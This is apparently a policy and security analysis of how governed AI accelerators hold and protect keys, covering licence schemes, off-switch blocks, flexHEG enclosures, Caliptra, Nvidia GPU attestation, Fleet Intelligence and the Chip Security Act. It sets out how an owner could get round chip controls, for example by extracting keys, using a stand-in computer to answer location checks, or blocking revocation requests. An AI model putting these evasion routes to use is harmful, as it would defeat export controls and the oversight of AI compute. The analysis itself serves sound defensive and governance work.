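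Independent keys force an attacker to repeat the attack on each chip, but repeating it may be trivial. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and $50 to repeat. Defeating the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would cost $100,050 with a shared secret and $220,000 with independent keys and a careful verifier. If the attack is a program that costs $1 to run on each chip, independent keys raise the total only to $102,400. The software-only attack on Milan is more worrying than WireTap in this respect, because an operator could in principle run it on a building full of servers without opening any of them.

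The causes can also combine. Every Milan processor has the same firmware key and the same flaw in its permanent code. An attacker who has extracted one Milan seed can forge attestations that a careless verifier will accept from any number of machines. Even if AMD gave every chip in the next product a separate firmware key, the attacker could still exploit the flaw and the careless verifier.

A common flaw is the hardest of the three to avoid because chips of one model are copies of one design, whereas a shared secret and a verifier that accepts any genuine device are choices. The maker can still raise c, as Petrie's many small locks are meant to do.

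### What laboratory work cannot measure

None of these studies shows what it would cost to repeat an extraction on thousands of accelerators. One set of equipment running without a break would take 25 days to process 2,400 machines at 15 minutes each, or 75 days at 45 minutes each. Ten sets would take two and a half days at the faster rate and cost less than $10,000 in total. These figures leave out the time to open and prepare each machine, skilled workers' wages, and machines broken in the process. The published results give no failure rate from which to estimate these.

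The extraction times also come from servers, whose memory is on removable modules. The equipment for WireTap and *TEE.fail* goes between the modules and their sockets. High-end AI accelerators normally have their memory sealed into the same package as the processor, so that equipment would not fit. An attacker would need a different method, which might be much more expensive or, if it exploited a firmware flaw, much cheaper.

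Intel and AMD had also excluded physical attacks from the threats they designed these processors to resist. The results are good evidence that ordinary commercial protection will not stop an owner with a modest budget, but they don't show how long a chip designed to resist its owner would last. Published research is also a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because researchers who fail to break a processor seldom publish.

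A laboratory attacker also doesn't have to hide, whereas a smuggler with stolen keys would have to keep 2,400 false identities consistent for years while a verifier looked for duplicates and implausible reports. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used *TEE.fail* outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because a forged attestation passes the standard check just as a genuine one does.

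## Key designs proposed for governed AI accelerators

Published designs for governed accelerators have to allow for an owner who wants to defeat the chip's controls, whereas Intel and AMD built their server processors for customers who keep strangers out of the data centre. Most of the governed designs store no licensing secret in the chip, so the most valuable secret is the key the authority uses to sign licences.

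### Licences checked by firmware

Petrie designed the 2024 licensing scheme to be deployed quickly. It needs no new hardware on chips that already have some common security features, so a manufacturer could deliver it as a firmware update, perhaps within a year.

At start-up, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The firmware then checks the licence's signature, device number and licence number, and lets the chip run until it has used up its allowed clock cycles.

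This order of checks puts the manufacturer's key above the regulator's. Anyone with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that contains a different regulator's public key or skips the licence check. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of a group of regulators might have to sign each licence, so that one leaked key would not be enough. A thief could get around that quorum by using the manufacturer's single key or persuading an employee to hide a back door in an official release.

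Keeping the regulator's public key in firmware lets the manufacturer replace it in the next firmware version if the private key leaks. A version counter in the chip then prevents a return to the old firmware. But the owner has to install the new version, and a smuggler with the stolen key has no reason to.

Petrie would therefore like owners to prove that they have updated. Each chip would use its own private key to sign a report of the oldest firmware it still accepts, and the manufacturer would keep a record of every chip's public key. The same report could show that the owner has used up old licences instead of stockpiling them. So the design works best with an attestation secret in every chip, even though it has no licensing secret to extract.

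### Thousands of locks on one chip

The 2024 design also needs secure memory to store the numbers of used licences, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. A chip without that memory could instead send the regulator a request containing random data and accept only a licence issued for that request.

Petrie's 2025 off-switch uses this method in its many small locks, called security blocks. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors.

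Each block controls an operation, such as addition or data routing, and has no allowance when the chip powers on. When the block receives a licence for its random number, it adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops permitting operations. The authority doesn't have to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in a shielded room at an unknown address.

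The factory fixes the authority's public key in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are part of the circuit's physical pattern. An owner who photographs the whole block under a microscope learns only a public key. Altering the circuit, for example with a focused ion beam that cuts and rewires microscopic structures, would require thousands of precise edits on every chip.

Nobody has built this yet. In an April 2026 review of the field, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. He also noted that the layout leaves the blocks exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

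Petrie proposes adding other types of block to the same chip, in case an attacker finds a flaw in the main type. One type replaces the random number with a block number and a counter, and still contains no secret. The symmetric type stores a 256-bit secret key that the authority also holds. The simplest type uses no cryptography. Instead, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block, each request lists 50 positions, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions.

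Each such licence reveals up to 50 bits of the secret. Petrie calculates that after five years an attacker who had recorded every licence would know at most half of the secret and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a new one, which would take about a year at one guess per second. This estimate looks optimistic for the worst case. If the attacker can get a fresh request before each guess, he has a three-in-four chance of getting each bit right, because he knows half of the bits and guesses half of the rest correctly. He would then succeed about once in 1.8 million attempts, which would take about three weeks at the same rate. He would still have to forge a licence for every block of this type, though he could work on them all at once.

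Both types also require the authority to keep a copy of every block's secret. A million chips with a thousand symmetric blocks each would have a billion keys. At 32 bytes per key, the list would be 32 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different layout, known as flexHEG. A separate guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds them both. The processor can report how the owner has used the chip and enforce rules, such as a licence requirement. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system erases the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

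Unlike the main off-switch, flexHEG needs a secret in every device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the enclosure itself could supply the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small, random differences between manufactured objects into a number. Here the object could be a conductive mesh inside the enclosure's wall. The device measures the mesh whenever it needs the key, and drilling through the wall changes the measurements and so destroys the key. The method needs no battery, unlike intrusion sensors, which must keep running when the power is off.

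However, producing the key from the PUF may take seconds, so a fast attack could succeed before the device detects it. Each time it is produced, the key also has to pass through wires and temporary storage, where a probe might read it.

A more basic requirement is that losing the key must stop the chip from working. The device could use the key to decrypt firmware that the chip cannot run without. But chips of one model normally run the same firmware. As Petrie and Aarne point out, an attacker who obtains one decrypted copy can unlock all his devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Although the keys would be independent, they would all protect the same file, as the keys of AACS players did. Encrypting calibration settings tuned to each chip would be better, unless the attacker learned how to recreate them.

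FlexHEG devices also need keys to communicate with each other. Each device generates a temporary session key and sends it to every approved recipient, encrypted with that recipient's public key. Using the same session key for all recipients saves computation, but in a cluster of 1,000 devices that all exchange data, a single compromised device would hold the session keys of the other 999 and could read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices occasionally sign a fingerprint of their recent traffic with their private keys. This would expose forgeries but would not stop the compromised device from reading the traffic.

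| Design | Licensing secret in the chip | Other secrets in the chip | Secrets outside the chip that control the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (2024) | None | Attestation key, ideally | Regulators' licence keys and the manufacturer's firmware key |
| Off-switch, main block (2025) | None | None | Authority's licence key |
| Off-switch, symmetric and stored-secret blocks (2025) | A different secret in each block | None | List of every block's secret |
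| FlexHEG (2025) | None, if licences use public keys | Signing key and session keys | Keys of the parties who approve updates |

### If someone steals the issuer key

Leaving the licensing secret out of the chip makes the issuer key the main target. Stealing that key would compromise the whole fleet, as extracting a fixed global secret would, but the issuer key is much harder to get. It might be kept in a few guarded rooms, whereas a global secret is stored in every chip, and the chips belong to other people.

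If the private key leaks, every existing chip with the matching public key in mask ROM will accept forged licences for as long as it works, because nobody can replace the public key. Petrie accepts this risk because a key written into the chip after manufacture might be wrong, either accidentally or deliberately.

If the authority stopped issuing licences under the stolen key, only honest owners' chips would halt, because the thief could issue licences for his own. Apart from the risk of theft, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises full-chip off-switches as too drastic because they also interrupt harmless work on the same system.

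The authority could also lose its key altogether. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop when their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations, although each backup gives a thief another target.

#### Quorum signing

A quorum reduces the risk of both theft and loss. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking a firmware update. The device has a list of approved parties, counts the valid signatures from different parties on the list, and accepts the update once it has k of them.

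Suppose each of three regulators has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief, and a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when an owner needs a licence. With only one regulator, those are the risks for the whole fleet. If any two of the three must sign, the risks fall to 0.03% and 0.7%. If all three must sign, the chance of a successful theft is one in a million, but 14% of licence requests fail. These figures are illustrative and assume the regulators fail independently. If all three keep their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw could expose them all.

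The choice of signers is also political, because whoever controls the licence-signing key can shut down other people's chips by refusing to sign. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats this key as the governing authority and suggests that a regulator, an escrow service or a group of representatives (a minimum number of whom must sign) could hold it. Ansari found no working prototype in which several parties jointly authorise training runs, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

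In flexHEG, an update can change the list of parties who approve later updates, so the other parties can remove a regulator whose key has leaked. The guarantee processor could also block any chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months, which would force owners to adopt the new list. But a thief who has stolen k keys can use the same procedure to remove all the legitimate signers. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring more signatures for more important updates, and a change to the list would be a good candidate for the highest requirement.

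A list in mask ROM cannot change in this way. Designers could instead use a threshold signature, in which the regulators hold shares of one private key and together produce one ordinary signature. The regulators can periodically replace their shares without changing the public key, so a thief would have to steal k shares between replacements.

#### Batches and algorithms

Petrie's remedy of using separate issuer keys for different batches works only if the batches are small. For one stolen key to affect fewer than 10,000 chips, a fleet of a million would need more than 100 keys. Mask ROM makes this awkward because the pattern that prints the circuit also sets the key, so each batch needs a different pattern. Writing keys into the chips after manufacture would allow much smaller batches, but would bring back the tampering risk that Petrie chose mask ROM to avoid.

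*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends giving each customer as random a mix of devices as possible, so that an attacker who has sabotaged one batch can't arrange to buy it. The same rule would stop a smuggler from unlocking a whole shipment with one stolen issuer key. None of this helps if the authority keeps all the private keys in one building and someone breaks into it.

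Using several signature algorithms addresses a different danger, that an attacker might compute the private key from the public one. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this for the elliptic-curve signatures in Petrie's main design. Petrie therefore suggests different algorithms for different blocks, some of them quantum-resistant. Since a chip needs nearly all its blocks, the attacker would have to break every algorithm. If a chip instead accepted a licence signed with any one of the algorithms, breaking the weakest would be enough, just as one player key was enough for a DVD pirate.

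Using several algorithms doesn't help if all the private keys are stored together and a thief finds them. But if a different regulator held the key for each algorithm, the blocks would require every regulator to sign. The chips would also stop whenever one regulator refused.

### Where a chip's own key comes from

Attestation requires a secret key in the chip, however the authority arranges licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls protecting this key the main security issue in verifying a chip's location. If existing chips do not protect it well enough, new ones would probably take at least two more years, according to the paper.

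A manufacturer can generate the key and inject it into the chip, which is simple and works even if the chip has no good source of random numbers. But the manufacturer then has the key, at least briefly, as does any machine or employee that handles it. Alternatively, the chip can generate a key pair and export only the public key, so no one outside the chip ever has the private key. The factory then issues a certificate for the public key.

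The theft of SecurID secrets in 2011 showed how dangerous the manufacturer's copies can be. SecurID was a small token, made by the security company RSA, that employees used to log in to their company's network. It displayed a new code about once a minute, computed from the time and a secret number, called a seed, unique to that token. The employer's server held a copy of the seed so that it could compute the same code, and RSA kept copies as well.

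In March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID from its network. In June it acknowledged that somebody had used that information in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace customers' tokens, of which about 40 million were in use. RSA did not say at the time exactly what the intruders had taken, but former executives later confirmed that it included seeds.

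An attacker who extracted the seed from one token could have imitated only that token. But RSA kept a list of the seeds, which made millions of independent secrets almost equivalent to one global secret, and the intruders never had to open a token. To log in, an attacker also needed to know whose token it was and usually that person's PIN. An AI chip has no PIN to provide this extra protection. RSA could also send its customers new tokens, but replacing a million accelerators is hardly possible.

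SecurID's servers needed the seeds because they checked each code by computing it themselves. A verifier that uses public-key signatures needs only a list of public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the factory should publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them. A thief gains nothing by copying such a list, and if he added a fake chip to one, comparing it with the others would reveal the change.

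Generating keys on the chip does not guarantee that they are independent. If the designer builds a random number generator whose output he can predict, he can compute every chip's key without extracting any. This would be worse than linked keys, which can be computed only after a threshold number of them have been extracted. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. A chip could combine random sources from several designers, as Petrie proposes for the numbers in licence requests. The key would then be unpredictable as long as at least one source was.

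Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices, and examine some of those under a microscope. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000 altered devices, the chance would exceed 99.99%. But sampling can only find chips that differ from the approved design, so it would miss a weakness in the design itself.

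### What Caliptra specifies

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it, and the industry group CHIPS Alliance maintains it. Ansari notes that the flexHEG reports recommend such open designs for the guarantee processor.

The Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance covers identity and measurement. Caliptra records a fingerprint of the code and settings a chip starts with, and reports it in attestations that depend on a random secret unique to that chip. The specification leaves metering and licensing for the chip's designer to add.

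The attestation keys come from a method called DICE. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes how a one-way function combines the unique device secret with a measurement of the next program to produce that program's own secret. Each program can do the same for the one after it. If the owner alters a program, its measurement changes, and so do all the secrets derived from it, so the altered program cannot sign with the old key. The method still depends on the unique device secret, because anyone who extracts it can compute the keys for any program, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's root seeds.

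CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a factory process in which a testing machine uses a routine on the Caliptra core to program the device secret into fuses. The core then produces a certificate request, which the machine passes to a hardware security module. The module checks an authentication code on the request and endorses the certificate. The private key does not have to leave the chip. If the core also generates the device secret with its own random number generator, the factory has no device secrets to keep in a list like RSA's.

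Some shared secrets remain. The security module can check the authentication code only if it has the same key as the chip. If many chips share that key, someone who learned it might get a certificate for a fake chip, though they would also have to get the request into the factory's system. Slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2023) show that Caliptra encrypts the most sensitive fuse values and decrypts them with internal "class keys". The name suggests that a whole class of chips shares these keys. If so, a leaked class key would be dangerous mainly if someone had also kept a file of the encrypted values, as with Intel's reported wrapping key.

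Caliptra also offers a partial answer to the problem of replacing a public key in silicon. According to CHIPS Alliance's documentation, its fuses hold a 384-bit fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys and bits for revoking individual keys. Four of these bits are for elliptic-curve keys, and two quantum-resistant types, ML-DSA and LMS, have four and 32 bits respectively. A manufacturer can therefore commit to several keys in advance, sign with one, and burn a fuse to retire it if it leaks. CHIPS Alliance (2025) also lists a quantum-resistant form of DICE among the features of Caliptra 2.

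A licensing authority could likewise keep spare private keys offline until it needed them. But revoking a stolen key means burning a fuse in the chip, and an owner who has the stolen key will not help do that. The chip could instead move to the next key automatically, for example after every hundred licences, so that a stolen key would stop working at the next change. This requires a counter that the owner can't reset.

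Another Caliptra fuse could undo part of this protection. A 128-bit field records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, but burning one separate bit disables this check. The designer of a governed chip would have to ensure that the owner could never burn that bit.

### What ten thousand keys would cost

Suppose there are 1,000,000 governed accelerators, each relying on a secret it holds. An attacker has acquired 10,000 of them and wants to free them all from control. The verifier rejects duplicate identities. The prices below are illustrative assumptions. In the middle column, each extraction costs $50,000. In the last column, the first extraction costs $50,000 and each later one costs $500.

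| Key arrangement | Extractions needed | Cost at $50,000 each | Cost if repeats are $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed global secret | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Linked keys, threshold of 40 | 40 | $2 million | $69,500 |
| Independent keys | 10,000 | $500 million | about $5 million |

How much independent keys raise the cost of an attack depends on the cost of each repeat extraction. Compared with a global secret, they make the attack 10,000 times as expensive if every extraction is equally hard, but only about 100 times as expensive if repeat extractions are cheap.

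Whether the extra cost deters an attacker depends on what the chips are worth to them. If each chip is worth $30,000, the 10,000 are worth $300 million. Spending $500 million to unlock them makes no commercial sense, while $5 million adds less than 2% to their price. But some attackers aren't looking for a profit. The main adversary in Petrie's 2025 design is a secret project with about $1 billion, which could pay $300 million for the chips and another $500 million to unlock them. Extraction would have to cost $100,000 per chip to use up the project's whole budget by itself. Such a project would probably also consider the cost of bribing someone with access to the issuer key.

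Nobody has published the cost of a repeat extraction for a well-protected accelerator. Petrie and Aarne judge from public research that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to defeat. They think states can probably do it, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

An enclosure that destroys the chip could raise that cost even if each attempt is cheap. Suppose an attempt costs $500 and fails half the time, and each failure ruins a $30,000 chip. To get 10,000 working chips, an attacker would need about 20,000 chips, spending $10 million on attempts and losing $300 million in hardware. If failures didn't destroy chips, making each attempt ten times as expensive would raise the total to only $100 million.

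Honest owners would bear some of the cost of this defence, because detectors sometimes go off by mistake. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand across the fleet, owners would lose 1,000 accelerators, worth $30 million in total.

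## Attestation, revocation and renewal for AI chips in use

No AI chip on sale in December 2026 is publicly known to need a regulator's licence to run. Nvidia builds identity keys into its data-centre GPUs and now requires some customers to show which of its chips they have and where they are, but this system does not stop a GPU from running if it fails the check.

### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

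The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a single-use random number. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with a private key on the device. An owner can't reuse an old report because its nonce wouldn't match.

The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia produces with each build of the GPU's start-up firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns, including the GPU's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its debugging functions are switched on. The results do not include a location, so although the report can prove which GPU signed it, the verifier needs another method to find out where that GPU is.

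The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the GPU's certificate. An intermediate authority signed that certificate, and a higher authority signed the intermediate's, in a chain that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. Nvidia (2023) lists a device root with two layers of intermediate certificates below it. A verifier that trusts the root can therefore check a GPU it has never seen.

Nvidia describes the layers in more detail for a network switch. The root certifies an authority at headquarters, which certifies separate issuers for each factory, and those issuers certify the devices. If GPUs follow the same pattern, someone who stole one factory issuer's key could certify fake GPUs until Nvidia revoked that issuer. Revoking it would also invalidate the certificate of every genuine GPU it had certified, much as revoking a batch key would.

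A certificate can't show whether its issuer has revoked it, so the verifier has to check separately. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Each response is valid for a limited time, 24 hours in Nvidia's example from September 2024. A verifier can reuse a response until it expires, or include a nonce in its request to make sure the response is new.

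The verifier also learns the reason for a revocation. Nvidia's software adds a warning to the result if the reason is a "hold", which in standard certificate systems is a suspension that the issuer can lift.

### What Fleet Intelligence checks

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a monitoring tool for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers to read the GPUs' temperature, power use, errors and workload and send the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent also collects signed reports from the GPUs. Nvidia's verification service checks these reports daily or on demand and marks each as a pass or a fail.

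Fleet Intelligence attests only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also monitors the older Hopper GPUs, but for those it relies entirely on reports from software running on the owner's server. Nvidia has published that software's source code, so an owner could presumably modify it to keep reporting Hopper GPUs that had been moved elsewhere.

The service estimates location from GPU readings and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia does not say in its description of the integrity check that the GPU itself signs the timed replies. If the server replies instead of the GPU, the delay shows only where the server is.

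On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* says this will let export officials audit the chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes a narrower rule that applies to "some" overseas providers, and adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. The tool had previously been voluntary, except that Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it for official partner status.

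Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold, since its cloud business alone runs hundreds of thousands. The figure also doesn't separate GPUs that can sign reports for the service from Hopper GPUs that can't.

Nvidia has given few details of how it will apply the new rule. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a start date or said exactly how locations will be checked during an audit.

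### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the diversion of exported AI chips, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to publish the final text and pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

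In June, the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed amendment to the defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

Commerce could choose timed location checks, site audits, or regular statements from a reliable company confirming that the company still has all its chips. The bill calls these statements "attestations", although they involve no signing key in the chip. Huizenga's text has no provisions on keys, certificates or revocation, so unless Commerce's regulations ruled it out, a manufacturer could sign every chip's location reports with one fixed global secret.

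The text also does not direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks, so the first checks would probably use whatever keys exported chips already contain. Commerce would have two years to complete its first assessment of stronger mechanisms and two more to require them. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that better mechanisms might therefore take about four years to arrive.

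Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. It would make copied identities easier to find, because a verifier can tell that a chip is in the wrong place only if it has a record of where the chip should be.

### Finding a copied identity

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur installs a Blackwell GPU and enrols it in Fleet Intelligence. During a repair, a technician extracts the GPU's signing key and sells a copy to someone in Frankfurt, who uses it to make an ordinary server pass for a protected GPU. *TEE.fail* demonstrated a similar attack without extracting an Nvidia key, by using attestation responses from a genuine GPU. The buyer in Frankfurt can use the copied key to sign such responses without access to the GPU.

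Both devices can now answer any nonce and present a valid certificate. Their reports carry the same unique identifier, but Nvidia's list of claims does not include whether that identifier has appeared elsewhere. To detect the duplicate, someone has to keep earlier reports and compare them.

Daily reports may not settle the matter quickly. A single change of location proves little, because a courier could fly a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Frankfurt between reports. Reports that alternated between the two cities every day would be much harder to explain.

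Timed challenges can expose the copy within seconds. If servers in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt each get a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the device that signed each reply can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server that received it. The cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so no single GPU could have sent both replies.

These comparisons work only if one party sees both reports. Nvidia's remote service receives the reports customers send it, but Nvidia also offers software that lets customers verify a GPU on their own machines. Nvidia might then see only a request for the certificate's status, or nothing if the customer reused an earlier answer. The verifier in Frankfurt could still detect the copy if it looked up the identifier in the chip record and found that the GPU belonged in Kuala Lumpur.

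A smuggler would probably avoid having two devices report under the same identity. He could ship the GPU to China and leave a cheap computer with the GPU's extracted key in Kuala Lumpur, so that only the computer reported, and from the right city. The computer would also need to report believable temperature and power readings, but the smuggler could record those from the GPU before shipping it.

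A site inspection could reveal missing GPUs. If stand-ins are answering for 240 of the 2,400 GPUs at a site, an inspector who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 240. The inspector would have to disconnect each chosen GPU and see whether its signed answers stopped, because a stand-in can display any serial number on a screen.

Rehman warns that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to prepare. If each GPU has its own independent key and the inspector checks the signatures, an owner who has smuggled GPUs away could not pass by borrowing others for the day and would have to bring back the originals.

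### Revocation and the honest owner

Once someone detects the copy, a revocation could take effect within two days. Suppose a verifier checks a GPU once a day, and Nvidia revokes the certificate just after the verifier receives a "good" answer valid for 24 hours. The next check might still use that answer, so the copy would fail only at the check after that, almost 48 hours after the revocation. If the verifier requested a new answer for each check, the copy would fail within 24 hours.

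Detection is likely to take much longer. If a stand-in leaves no other trace and inspectors visit every six months, it will go undetected for three months on average. The issuer may then hesitate, as Intel did over its vulnerable processors.

Revocation would also affect the honest company in Kuala Lumpur, because its GPU has the same certificate as the copy. The GPU would keep computing but would fail its integrity checks. The company might lose customers who insist on attestation, and would have to explain the failure to export officials. In a system with compulsory licences, its GPU could stop working altogether.

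Nvidia could put the certificate on hold while it worked out which device was genuine. Each verifier would then have to decide whether to refuse the GPU because of a warning. Refusing it would temporarily turn away the honest owner, but accepting it would let the thief keep using the certificate. CyberLink faced the same choice with PowerDVD and accepted outdated machines.

To return the GPU to normal service, Nvidia would have to give it a key that the thief doesn't have. If the GPU derives its signing key from its firmware, as in the DICE method, and the thief has only that derived key, installing new firmware would give the GPU a new one. The issuer must also revoke the old certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, warns that under its scheme an old certificate becomes usable again if the device returns to its earlier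 state.

A thief who has the underlying device secret can compute the new key too, so the owner may need a new GPU. Nvidia's certificate site lists a page for reporting a compromise, but none for giving a new identity to a GPU already in use.

### Online checks, short-lived certificates and expiring licences

An issuer can withdraw its trust in a chip by revoking its certificate, declining to renew a certificate that expires soon, or refusing the chip its next licence. The first two matter only when someone checks the certificate, so a smuggler who uses his GPUs privately can ignore them, whereas the chip stops working when its licence expires.

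The intervals in this table are examples.

| Method | Longest delay after the issuer acts | What happens if the connection fails | What an isolated site needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily attestation with an online status check | About 2 days | The verifier must refuse honest chips or accept unchecked ones | A new status answer every day |
| Seven-day certificate | 7 days | The chip can prove its identity until the certificate expires | A new certificate every week |
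| Thirty-day licence | 30 days | The chip runs until the licence expires | A new licence every month |

Shorter renewal intervals limit how long a thief can use a key, and they add little work for the issuer. Checking a million chips once a day takes only about 12 checks a second. The main drawback is that a failure at the issuer can stop working chips. If chips needed a new licence every day, a two-day fault would stop every chip in the fleet.

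The issuer can reduce that risk by renewing licences early. If it renews a thirty-day licence every week, a chip can survive an outage of at least 23 days. But a smuggled chip would also keep running for 23 to 30 days after the issuer decided to stop renewing its licence.

Web browsers have commonly accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the server that reports whether it has been revoked, because refusing would have cut users off from working websites. An attacker who can block the request can therefore get a revoked certificate accepted. A chip owner could block requests on the network in his own building, so a regulator should run the verifier somewhere else, with its own connection to the status server.

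Short-lived certificates can also help expose copied keys. Suppose the device generates a new key pair at each renewal and uses the old key to request a certificate for the new one. If a thief has copied the old key, he and the owner will both try to renew with it. Whoever asks second will present a key that the issuer has already replaced, so the issuer can infer that two devices are using it. The method fails if the thief also has a permanent device secret that lets him compute each new key.

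Some data centres, such as those for classified work, have no outside connection. As Nvidia describes it, Fleet Intelligence can't cover them because it sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Even Nvidia's local verification software fetches reference values and certificate statuses from Nvidia's servers. Switching to another company's service may not remove this dependence. An Intel service, for example, checks a processor and a GPU together but forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia.

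A site with no network connection could still receive licences on a memory stick, but nobody could check its location by timing a reply, because a courier is far too slow. A regulator would need inspectors to confirm where the chips were, and they could bring the next month's licences with them. For connected clouds, frequent online checks seem a better first step than licences, because a fault in the checks would not stop anyone's work.

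### The power to switch chips off

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia also argued that built-in kill switches would give hackers a way to attack the chips.

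Requiring chips to renew expiring licences would partly address Nvidia's worry about hackers, because someone who stole the licensing key could only keep chips running. If chips instead obeyed an "off" command, someone who stole the key for signing it could shut down every data centre at once. An attacker could still stop licensed chips by keeping the issuer's servers offline until the licences expired.

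This does not address the Chinese regulator's concern, which is the issuer itself. In a trade dispute, a US authority could shut down a foreign data centre by not renewing its licences. Shorter licences would contain a theft sooner, but they would also let such a shutdown take effect sooner.

Nvidia already has a weaker power of this kind, since it can make verifiers reject a GPU by revoking its certificate. Owners may be unable to get a replacement certificate from anyone else. Nvidia (2025) states that the separate root-of-trust chips on some of its equipment support only attestation certificates that chain to Nvidia's own root.

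One response is to share control, which the Open Compute Project's scheme allows by letting a device hold certificates from several issuers at once. A buyer's government could certify the GPUs under its own root, and verifiers in that country could still trust them after Nvidia revoked its certificates.

A quorum of licence signers could similarly include the buyer's regulator and give the United States no veto. But the other signers could then keep a chip running against US wishes. The United States may not accept that, because it uses export controls to act on its own judgement.

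Another reply is to limit what the mechanism can do. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a GPU or change how it works. Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing, which restricts a chip to certain places, though it leaves the department's other legal powers intact. The drawback is that if Nvidia sees a smuggled GPU running in China, it can only report it.

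This limit also lasts only until the firmware changes. A maker that can update a chip's firmware might add an off-switch later, so the current version should give little reassurance to a buyer who distrusts Nvidia. Requiring the buyer to approve each update would give stronger protection, but the buyer could then refuse security fixes too.

### What the public can audit

Nvidia's other answer is to let customers inspect the agent. They can read its source code or save a sample of its output to see what it would send. Such checks provide useful evidence that the agent only reads data, but they don't show how the GPU's firmware behaves or what Nvidia's cloud service does with the reports.

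Outsiders can't verify other claims by Nvidia. They can't count the 100,000 GPUs or measure how accurately the service locates them. They can't confirm how each GPU got its private key, or that nobody at the factory kept a copy. In its description of Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia doesn't mention checking whether the same identity appears in two places, so customers can't assume that the service does this.

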